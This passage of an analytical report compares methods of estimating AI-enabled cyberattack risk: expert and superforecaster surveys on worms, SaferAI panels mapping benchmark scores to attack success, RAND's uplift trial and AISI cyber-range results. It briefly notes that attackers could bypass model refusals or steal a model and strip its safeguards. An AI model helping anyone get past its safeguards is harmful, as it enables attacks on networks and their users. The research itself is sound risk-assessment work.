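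The definition of capability is a more serious problem. To keep the analysis simple, Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a class are equally capable. A capability of 25% then means a one-in-four chance that every TA2 hacker can launch a worm and a three-in-four chance that none can. But in the hypothetical study, ability varies within the class, with a quarter of these hackers able to write elite exploits. If ten TA2 hackers wanted to release a worm, and each had an independent 25% chance of being able to, the chance that at least one could do it would be about 94%. The survey's respondents put the number of TA2 hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so there could easily be more than ten willing ones. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate factor for the number of actors might have been preferable. Without one, the model may considerably understate the danger from the larger classes.

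### The estimated damage

Respondents supplied the probabilities. The authors, who considered damage a matter of economics more than of cybersecurity, set their own range of $1 billion to $150 billion for one worm. They then combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. Halstead and Righetti report that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The estimates are very uncertain, with the top of the 90% interval between ten and a hundred times the bottom for the authors, experts and superforecasters alike. The choice of statistical distribution mattered much less, usually changing the median by less than 20%.

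For the direct questions, respondents estimated two things without using the risk model: the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the total damage they expected from all data-damaging worms that year. The table shows the median answers. The baseline chances are calculated from the reported increases, and the other figures are Halstead and Righetti's.

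| Estimate for 2026 | Group | Baseline | With Elite Exploit Uplift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | About 4.5 times |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | About 3.3 times |

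All four increases were between threefold and fivefold, so both groups thought the capability would greatly increase the risk. They differed more about the level of risk. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm was more than twice the superforecasters', both before and after the uplift.

Halstead and Righetti also converted the baseline chances into expected damage per year, by assuming that such a worm would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The result was $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). Both are close to the historical record, which Halstead and Righetti put at around $1 billion a year based on WannaCry and NotPetya. They count these as the only data-damaging worms between 2009 and 2025 that did at least $1 billion of damage.

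Those baseline figures imply average damage of about $20 billion per worm. Applying the same average to the higher probabilities gives marginal damage of about $6 billion a year for the experts and $2 billion for the superforecasters, which is within the risk model's range. This agreement supports the estimated probabilities more than the dollar amounts, because the authors provided the damage assumptions for both calculations.

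The answers on total damage don't fit nearly as well. They imply marginal damage of $52 billion a year for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster. Even the baseline totals are about ten times the historical figure, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. They expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, so smaller worms cannot easily explain the gap.

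The form of the question may explain some of it. Respondents gave probabilities for bands of total damage, and the organisers multiplied each probability by a damage figure for its band and summed the results. The median expert put a 20% chance on damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds about $0.1 billion to the expected damage if the middle of the band is used. The median chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was only 0.095%, but it adds about $5 billion. A large share of the total therefore depends on a chance of less than one in a thousand, and few people can tell 0.1% from 0.01% when they judge something that has never happened. This higher band is also far above the $150 billion that the authors consider a rough upper limit for a single worm. Respondents could correct the calculated total if it didn't match their beliefs, and the medians in the table are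 based on the figures they confirmed.

### Where the groups disagreed

The next table breaks the baseline risk into its parts. Each cell gives the authors' estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's. The first column is the chance that at least one member of the class would attack within a year if able. The other two are chances of success with twelve months of effort.

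| Class | Willing to attack | Can develop elite exploits | Can do the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| TA2 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| TA3 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| TA4 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| TA5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

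Halstead and Righetti, like the median respondents in both groups, thought it very likely that hobbyists and lone professionals would include somebody willing to release a worm, as low-skilled hackers regularly did before 2005, when security was weaker. Individual answers, however, ranged from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class. The largest disagreement was about TA3, which covers well-known criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist groups. Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of this class at 4%, while the median superforecaster put it at 90%. Halstead and Righetti argue that a worm that spreads everywhere attracts the police and may anger the government that shelters the group. They cite the criminals behind the Conficker worm of 2008, who never used it for a major attack after it had drawn worldwide attention. Terrorist groups might not care about these consequences,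 though none is known to have launched a major worm.

The experts thought it about as likely as not that a TA4 state would be willing, while the authors considered it very unlikely. North Korea, the most worrying TA4 state, probably launched WannaCry for money but has earned far more from targeted thefts since. This record could be read as proof of willingness or as a reason the country wouldn't bother again. The experts also disagreed with each other about whether TA4 states can develop elite exploits at all, with some answering 1% to 5% and others more than 50%. Their median of 27% falls between the two groups and may not reflect any expert's opinion.

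Multiplying the medians in the table gives a rough estimate of the chance of a worm in a year, which is about 4% using the authors' figures, 26% using the superforecasters' and 38% using the experts'. These percentages are cruder than the simulation, which used the whole spread of answers. The historical rate is about 13% a year. The authors' figure may be low partly because the model counts only attackers who can develop their own exploits, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits leaked from the American National Security Agency.

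The two groups also disagreed about which attackers pose the most risk. In the experts' median estimates, most of the baseline risk comes from TA5, the most capable states. In the superforecasters', criminal groups and TA4 states contribute about equally, and TA5 contributes less than half as much as either. A developer deciding whom its safeguards must stop would therefore get different advice from the two groups, even though their estimates of total damage are of the same order of magnitude.

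The broad agreement about the size of the risk, which Halstead and Righetti emphasise, is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. Where the authors found the evidence on capability ambiguous, they moved their own figures roughly into line with the survey. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, and every respondent had read the authors' briefing.

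The table also shows that the harm estimate depends heavily on how respondents interpreted the test result. Suppose that AI raised TA2's ability to develop elite exploits to 25% and had no other effect. Using the paper's own figures, these hackers would still have only an 8% chance of doing the rest of the work, so their yearly chance of attacking would be 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%. The total chance would rise from about 4% to about 6%. Using the experts' figures, it would not rise, because their median for the rest of the work is 0%. An increase of three to five times makes sense only if respondents expected AI to help with the other tasks too, or to help the stronger attackers, and a test of exploit development alone would not show whether either is true.

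### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

All of these estimates assume the least cautious release possible. In the first wave, respondents also judged how two other policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm.

Under one policy, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, works to block attempts to bypass those refusals, and secures it well enough to stop most thefts by individual hackers. Under the other, the public gets this restricted version for four months while selected defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three carefully vetted organisations that pay researchers to find flaws) use an unrestricted one. Anyone can then download the model without safeguards.

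The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but individual estimates varied widely and some respondents expected only a small reduction. Respondents generally thought refusals would mainly hinder TA1 and TA2. More sophisticated attackers could get past refusals, or steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. The extra danger in the scenario comes largely from weaker attackers gaining an ability that only the strongest have now, so if they could buy exploits from a thief, refusals would reduce the risk much less than the median respondents estimated.

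Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, who have a lot of software to protect and might find more flaws than they could patch. Halstead and Righetti think it is plausible that 90% of users of popular software install a patch within two weeks to three months of its release. By that estimate, four months would be enough for flaws that defenders found and patched promptly, but not for those they found near the end of that period. Some respondents also argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model indefinitely.

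The authors expect the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. In the first weeks or months after a release, AI would help both sides find flaws faster but would do little to make users install patches sooner. After six to twelve months, software that developers had checked with AI before selling it would begin to replace older products. The risk model's marginal figures leave out this benefit, but respondents who estimated the total directly could account for it. The direct estimates still rose at least threefold, perhaps because they covered only 2026 and respondents expected the dangerous period to come first.

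### Asking for the total or for its parts

Halstead and Righetti used both methods because each has a weakness that the other can reveal. A risk model lets readers follow the reasoning and see which factor causes a disagreement and where an experiment would help. But if the model leaves out something important, the total will be bad even if respondents answer every question well. Direct estimates can account for anything respondents think the model omits. They also require only one question and less explanation, so they are easier to collect from a large group.

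Research on forecasting partly supports both methods. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a problem into parts sometimes improves accuracy, but also studies in which simple models matched or beat complicated ones, especially where data were sparse. Each added factor requires another choice that outsiders may struggle to check, and errors in related factors can reinforce each other. For these reasons, they limited their model to capability, willingness and damage.

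Researchers at SaferAI, who led the S&P 500 study, prefer to break the estimate into more parts. Experts in their workshops said narrow questions were easier to reason about, and found it easier to agree on the answers. The researchers worry that people who estimate total damage directly will each have a different attack in mind, which happens fairly often even with narrow questions. A detailed model also lets them calculate how much of the added risk comes from each stage of an attack, and therefore which safeguards to prioritize.

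A critic of that approach has argued that experts would give better estimates if asked directly for the total harm, particularly when they know much more about an AI model than its benchmark scores. For example, attacks might become more common once they were profitable, and victims would then spend more on defence. Multiplying a fixed number of attacks by a fixed chance of success leaves out both reactions, which an expert estimating the total can consider. The critic also thought that consensus on narrow questions was a poor reason for using them. If experts agree on every factor but disagree on the total, they must disagree with the risk model, and reporting only its result hides this.

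SaferAI's researchers accepted that the fixed assumptions were probably their models' biggest drawback, but doubted that experts could reliably work out such reactions in their heads. They cited older studies that favour detailed questions, but conceded that multiplying the answers together could cancel any gain in accuracy. They had lacked the time and money to use both methods and check the detailed estimates against direct ones, but hoped to do so in future.

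The worm survey is a small version of that check, and its results give some support to each side. The direct estimates of total damage were about ten times too high by the historical standard, which suggests that people struggle to judge rare and enormous losses in one step. But the question about the chance of a single $10 billion worm was also direct, and its answers agreed well with history. Defining the event clearly may therefore matter more than how many parts the estimate is split into. The risk model revealed disagreements about criminals and states that were not visible in the totals, but it omitted leaked exploits and the number of hackers, which an experienced respondent might have considered unprompted.

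The comparison cannot show which method is more accurate. The direct estimates and the published figures on capability and willingness came from different survey waves. The second wave had half as many respondents as the first, and Anthropic's report on misuse came out between the two. Most of the answers also cannot be scored later, because they concern a hypothetical study and what would follow from it.

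## Expert panels that convert benchmark scores into attack success

Running a hacking benchmark is much easier than running the study that respondents to the worm survey had to imagine, so researchers at SaferAI have tried to base risk estimates on benchmark scores. They ask experts, as in the S&P 500 example, how likely an attacker is to succeed with a model that can solve exercises up to a given difficulty. A developer can then look up the estimate for a new model's score without assembling the experts again.

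### The pilot of March 2025

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues invited twenty specialists from think tanks, universities, research labs and governments to an online workshop. Eleven accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misread the question. The published answers come from seven people, but only five of them judged the three hardest exercises. One of the paper's authors is also a named participant.

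The experts judged only the malicious-software step of the S&P 500 scenario, where the criminal group has a 25% chance of success without a model's help. To show what a model could do, the researchers chose five Cybench exercises that involved attack more than defence and had some connection with malicious software. Cybench measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. For the five exercises, this ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and only four exercises in the benchmark had taken longer than that.

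The experts spent 15 minutes on each exercise. They used half of that time to read a description and write down a private estimate, then spent five minutes on discussion and the rest revising their estimates. They worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation in different groups. The averages in the table come from the revised estimates.

| Fastest human team's time | Experts | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
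|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 5 | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 5 | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 5 | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers fitted a curve to the answers with a Bayesian method, which gives less weight to points where the experts disagree and shows how uncertain the curve is between points. They then placed models of the time on the curve, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. These models raised the estimated chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. The estimate for a model able to solve all of Cybench was 40% to 65%.

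Most of that uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the groups. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles, whereas real malicious software involves many connected problems. Group B also thought few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. For the hardest exercise, the individual answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, so the average of 58% was not close to anyone's answer.

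A capability threshold derived from the curve depends on whose answers are used. Suppose a developer decided to add safeguards once a model doubled the attackers' chance of success, to 50%. Group A's answers would put the threshold at the four-hour exercise, and the combined average would put it at the hardest one. Under Group B's answers, no exercise in the study would trigger the safeguards.

Discussion may have widened the gap. One member of Group A raised an estimate for the four-hour exercise from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had privately answered 55% and 60%. But the groups' private estimates already differed for the 42-minute exercise, after only one short discussion, so some of the disagreement probably came from who was in each group. Discussion was also useful. A member of Group B lowered an estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's.

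The format caused other problems. Because the exercises came in order of difficulty, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. The scenario also didn't specify how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, or how good the criminals were at using a model, and some participants asked about these details. Some assumed that the model could solve an exercise reliably, while others assumed it had done so once.

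First solve time is an imperfect measure too, since tedious work can make an exercise take longer. The average estimate hardly changed between the 42-minute exercise and the two-hour one, and an expert who lowered their estimate said the longer exercise needed less creativity.

### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a much larger study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, which applied the same idea to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Human experts estimated the uplift in only one of them. In that scenario, an OC3 group of about ten criminals attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

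The SaferAI study uses four risk factors. The researchers estimated each of them without AI and multiplied the most likely values:

Expected damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Expected damage = 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps. Some inputs are rough. The researchers estimated the number of attempts per year at 150 from the group's working capacity, 350 from past attacks and 400 from how often the group would need a payout to stay motivated, and they settled on 200.

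The researchers next looked for benchmarks that models had not yet mastered, that specialists trusted, and that resembled real attacks. Each benchmark also needed a fixed scoring rule and tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. They considered 24 and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple choice or another language model did the marking. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a collection of real software flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward, and the researchers used the version in which the model has to find the flaw itself.

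BountyBench has no equivalent of first solve time, and reward size was a poor guide to difficulty. The researchers therefore had a language model rank the exercises in four ways: scoring each one's difficulty, estimating how long a human would need, repeatedly removing the easiest remaining exercise, and repeatedly removing the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each exercise points for its position on each list and adds them up. A security expert then independently ranked some of the exercises as a check.

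The researchers approached 43 experts for the panel, and nine accepted. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities in the scenario at five levels of model ability, which made 50 estimates per round, each with a range, a confidence level and written reasons. To limit the number of estimates, the researchers left out any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the online discussion between the two rounds. The experts had far more time than the pilot's 15 minutes per exercise, but the process takes weeks or months, which helps explain why the researchers did it for only one scenario.

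### How the answers become a distribution

The researchers turned each expert's answer into a probability distribution. They treated the best guess as the peak, since people asked for a best guess tend to give the value they think most likely, and fitted the spread to the expert's range. For probabilities they used a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%. For quantities such as the number of groups they used a related distribution, called PERT, with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

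Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation draws the values for all the factors from one expert, picked at random. This keeps each expert's estimates together, so someone who expects AI to help at every stage produces consistently high totals. But one expert can also have a large effect on the average. If eight experts' answers implied average damage of $100 million and the ninth's implied $2 billion, the combined average would be about $311 million, roughly three times the figure implied by the other eight.

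### One step followed through the calculation

For example, the researchers estimated that attackers without AI have a 60% chance of gaining initial entry to the company's network, with a range of 25% to 90%. They relied on judgement because the published data they consulted on software flaws did not give success rates for attacks. The estimate assumes that the attackers have already found a company with a suitable weakness.

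They linked this step to BountyBench, whose exercises involve flaws in internet-facing software. The human experts agreed that a model able to solve only the easier exercises would hardly help. They expected the chance of success to jump once a model could solve the harder ones, which require finding the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in, and some thought it could then approach 100%. The paper summarises this discussion but doesn't tabulate the panel's numbers for the step.

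The appendix does give figures from simulated experts, which are copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers instructed to answer as five kinds of security specialist. The table shows their estimates for this step and, for comparison, for the number of criminal groups. Each cell gives the most likely value, then the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Factor | Without AI | Best models of October 2025 (simulated experts) | Model that solves the whole benchmark (simulated experts) |
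|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Number of groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |

If the chance of successful entry rose from 60% to 66% and nothing else changed, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to about 7.0%, and expected damage from $102 million to about $113 million. At a 77% chance of entry, expected damage would be about $131 million. These figures come from multiplying the most likely values, as in the researchers' baseline calculation, and the full simulation would give different totals.

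Even if entry were certain, the damage would rise only to about $170 million, because a 60% chance can increase by at most two-thirds. The number of groups has no such limit, so a single answer from an expert who thinks AI would bring in ten times as many criminals multiplies the estimated damage by ten.

### What the nine human experts disagreed about

The experts' estimates of unbounded quantities (the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage) varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread in the quantity estimates also grew as the exercises got harder, while the spread in the probability estimates stayed about the same. Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out that the 100% ceiling on probabilities may explain part of the difference, and that some of the rest is probably real uncertainty about what solving a very hard exercise would mean for criminals.

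The discussion suggests that the uncertainty comes partly from questions on which a benchmark provides very little evidence. On the number of groups, some experts argued that a lack of technical skill was not what kept people out of the ransomware business. New attackers usually work with an established operator, and they need a name that victims take seriously. One well-known operator asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought that newcomers could manage without an operator, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. On the number of attempts, the experts accepted that a model could automate the slowest technical work, but weren't sure that a group would want to attract more attention by attacking more often.

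The researchers also checked whether the experts knew when to be uncertain. In principle, an expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. This check only compares experts with the group, which could be wrong.

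Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for all five exercises linked to a factor. Because the panel had nine experts, a slip by one affects a ninth of the simulated results.

When the researchers combined the estimates, the humans' estimate of total damage rose steadily with the model's ability, and the chance of extreme losses grew too. With AI, more than three-quarters of the simulated values lay below the average. A developer who used the average as the expected damage would therefore be relying mainly on the most pessimistic answers about groups, attempts and costs. Those answers may be right, since cyberattacks occasionally cause enormous losses, but the researchers think separate estimates of extreme losses would be more accurate.

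### Results that came from simulated experts

The study compares scenarios using the simulated experts' estimates, because humans estimated uplift for only one scenario. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest increase was for amateurs committing invoice fraud, where the simulated experts thought AI already helped with writing convincing messages and researching victims. A model that could solve every exercise in both benchmarks would add considerably more expected damage overall.

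AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the uplift in every scenario. The number of attempts per group was never the main cause. In one scenario, in which small groups steal data and extort the victim, attacks became slightly less likely to succeed, but total damage still rose because there were more attacks, an increase that success rates alone would not show.

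The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states, where current AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suspect the result is also partly an artefact of how the simulated experts gave their ranges.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the baseline number of groups is most likely 10, but could be as low as 1 or as high as 40. The PERT formula gives a mean of 13.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the most likely number to 11, with a narrower range of 6 to 16. The mean is now 11, so the modelled number falls by almost a fifth even though the expert predicted a rise. Several of the study's baselines were lopsided in this way, and the simulated experts did not consistently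 reproduce the baseline ranges.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and describe the results as illustrations of what such models can provide. They still consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which safeguards to work on first. Comparisons between scenarios seem less reliable than this suggests, since a change in the width of a range can make one scenario look safer than another. The results also fall short of the goal in the researchers' methodology paper, where Murray, Barrett and colleagues hope to support claims such as 90% confidence that a model with a given score would bring expected damage above $1 billion a year.

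### When the exercise has little to do with the step

Some links between exercises and attack steps are hard to defend. The last step of the ransomware scenario is getting the victim to pay. The researchers linked it to Cybench because some of that benchmark's exercises involve cryptography, and better encryption might make a victim more willing to negotiate. They admit that neither benchmark suits the step, and they think the size of the ransom may have little to do with either.

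Many of the human experts also found it hard to estimate a model's success in a negotiation from its performance on a hacking exercise, and this was one of the probabilities they disagreed about most. Some pointed out that a model's abilities used to rise together, so a good programmer was usually a good writer as well. Newer training methods can make a model excellent at technical work without making it more persuasive. If so, a Cybench score is weaker evidence of negotiating ability now than it would have been a few years ago.

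Differences in relevance between exercises are a problem even where the link is sensible. For entry into the network, the panel thought that one exercise might indicate more uplift than harder ones because it was closer to what the attackers would be doing. The method cannot account for this because it assumes that a model which can solve a given exercise can also solve every easier one, so the estimate should never fall as the exercises get harder.

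The human estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench exercises than with Cybench exercises. This could mean that real software flaws are better evidence about attacks than competition puzzles are, as Group B in the pilot would have expected. But the five BountyBench exercises may have covered a wider range of difficulty, and the two benchmarks were linked to different factors, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

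### Attack steps that can only succeed or fail

In the risk model, an attacker either completes a step or fails, and a single failure ends the attack. Real attacks often partly succeed. In the ransomware scenario, the model counts criminals who steal a company's data but fail to encrypt its systems as having failed and done no damage. Yet they could still demand money to keep the data private, and some of the sources Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite describe a trend towards this kind of extortion. If AI helped criminals steal data more than it helped them encrypt systems, the model would miss part of the harm.

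Attackers may need to gain higher privileges or move to another machine several times in one attack, but the experts gave one probability for all of these attempts. So they had to guess how many attempts there would be and whether a method that worked once would work again.

The researchers assume that attackers always complete their preparation, because otherwise there would be no attack to count. AI can improve the quality of that preparation, but the benefit has to be included in the estimates for later steps. An expert who considers each step separately could easily leave it out.

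These simplifications are practical, since each additional branch or degree of success would require more estimates from experts who were already giving 50 per round. But they make a low figure harder to interpret, because it could mean that AI helps little or that it helps in a way the model doesn't represent.

### Placing a real model on the scale

Once the experts have answered, someone still has to decide which exercise represents a particular model. Models don't solve exercises in a neat order. OpenAI's o3, in the company's Codex programming tool, found the flaws in five BountyBench exercises, which stood at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the difficulty ranking. The researchers added these positions to get 113. They then added up the ranking from the easiest exercise and stopped before the total exceeded 113:

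1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore treated the model as able to solve exercise 14 and every easier exercise. This credits it with many exercises that it failed and ignores three much harder ones that it solved. The model also had three attempts at each exercise, which makes it look more reliable than it was.

The human panel had judged only five exercises from each benchmark, so the researchers had to round down further, to the hardest of those five that the model could be expected to solve. For BountyBench they chose an exercise that the appendix ranks 13th in one passage and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, their rule would have selected an exercise ranked third, and the panel's estimates for current models assume too much ability.

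With Cybench, the rounding went the other way, toward an easier exercise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the exercises in Anthropic's tests, which the researchers translated into a first solve time of about 45 minutes. The nearest easier exercise that the human experts had judged had a first solve time of 11 minutes. The simulated experts had judged ten exercises, including one at 43 minutes, so the two sets of estimates for "current" AI describe models of different ability.

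Benchmark scores also approach their maximum as models improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of a slightly smaller set of its exercises in autumn 2025. The best BountyBench score rose from 5% to 12.5% during 2025, and the researchers warn that the benchmark's public ranking did not yet include newer models. These scores are all at least a year old. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level for cyber, so the estimates for a model that solves every task are probably now a better guide to the strongest systems than those labelled state of the art.

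The experts' estimates may not be a good guide for long. Once a model solves the hardest exercise, any stronger model gets the same estimate, even if it is much more dangerous. Extending the scale requires another panel to judge harder exercises. This weakens one of the method's main advantages, that a developer can reuse the experts' answers as models improve.

### What capability tests leave out

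Cisco researchers Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argue that tests of a model's cyber capabilities do not capture real-world risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite them to support the point that a benchmark measures one ability at a time, whereas harm also depends on how abilities combine, how attackers behave, whom they target and which attack path they take. Lukošiūtė and Swanda both took part in the pilot workshop for this method, and Swanda co-authored the later study.

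SaferAI's researchers largely agree, and regard the risk model as the remedy. The model includes the number of attackers, their victims and the damage, so a high benchmark score does not automatically mean a high risk. This answers part of the objection, but the experts still had to use a benchmark score to estimate how AI would change those other factors. Their discussion of deposits, reputations and police attention suggests that they learned little about criminal behaviour from the score.

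The researchers also reply that the method is not limited to benchmarks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues list red-teaming (in which testers try to misuse a model), uplift studies and incident reports as other indicators that experts could convert into risk estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had already concluded from the pilot that building more hacking competitions would not help. They recommended tests that more closely resemble the real task, and combinations of tests with different weaknesses.

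Using more indicators would give the experts much more work. If each factor depended on five levels of Cybench and five levels of BountyBench, the experts would have to judge 25 combinations per factor, or 250 across the ten factors in each round. The researchers suggest asking only about the combinations most likely to matter, or estimating an underlying ability from several tests and linking the risk to that ability.

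Uplift studies would replace part of the guesswork with measurements of how well attackers perform with and without a model. But they are expensive, they apply only to existing models, and nobody can run a realistic one with the spies of a leading state. SaferAI's researchers use benchmarks partly because an expert can imagine a model that solves an exercise no current model can. The human panel's estimates of groups, attempts and damage were furthest apart for this imagined model.

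Murray, Barrett and colleagues compare their method with that of Rodriguez and colleagues, who asked experts to identify bottlenecks, defined as steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required. A test result is easier to relate to this saving than to a criminal's chance of success. But a developer with a limit on expected damage would also need to estimate how many more attacks the saving would lead to.

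## How expert estimates compare with trials, cyber ranges and real incidents

In May 2026 RAND published an uplift study commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. SaferAI's researchers would like to use studies of this kind in their risk models. The expert panels had estimated how much more often people would succeed with a model's help, while RAND measured this by giving people a model and counting how often they succeeded.

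### RAND's trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills. Half could use AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half could not. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of challenges covering a simulated attack from start to finish.

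AI access made little measurable difference. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. This difference could also be due to chance, and AI may have changed which participants finished and were therefore compared.

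The lack of a clear effect is weak evidence against the panels, because the trial was too small to detect the effects they expected. The S&P 500 panel thought that models available in early 2025 would raise a criminal group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. If the true rates in the trial were 25% without AI and 35% with it, a trial with about 78 people in each group would measure the difference with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so it could easily fail to show a real gain of 10 points. RAND would have needed about 325 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. The harder chains could reveal even less, because completion rates near zero in both groups don't show whether AI helped people get halfway.

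The trial is most directly relevant to experts' estimates of the chance of success, and only for attackers near the bottom of RAND's scale, whereas the S&P 500 scenario concerns an organised criminal group. The faster times are relevant to how many attacks a person could launch, and the onboarding effect to how many people could become attackers. But RAND's participants had agreed to attempt the challenges, so their results don't measure how many people would want to commit a crime, whom they would choose as victims, or how much damage they would do.

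The panels assumed that attackers had full use of a model, but in the trial, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested people using models with working safeguards, and they might have done better with an unrestricted model.

The results also leave the dispute within the S&P 500 panel unresolved. The larger gain among novices fits Group A's view, and the failures on the harder chains fit Group B's doubts about how well criminals would use a model.

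### The same challenges a few months later

RAND's researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs, using the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours.

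The researchers gave the models simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out such attacks. This is an inference, because no novices took part in the second test. At least one result also deserves less weight, because a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

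Even so, the trial was already out of date when it came out. It tested models from 2025, and RAND published the new results four weeks after the trial's. A developer that had used the measured uplift to set a capability threshold would have relied on evidence about chatbots when attackers could already use agents that did the work themselves. This supports SaferAI's and GovAI's choice to ask experts about models that did not exist yet.

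### Simulated networks as a measure of capability

In its own tests, AISI places a model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and records how far it gets without a human attacker. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

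The table shows how often models completed each range. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

| Range | Model | AISI's results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
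| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

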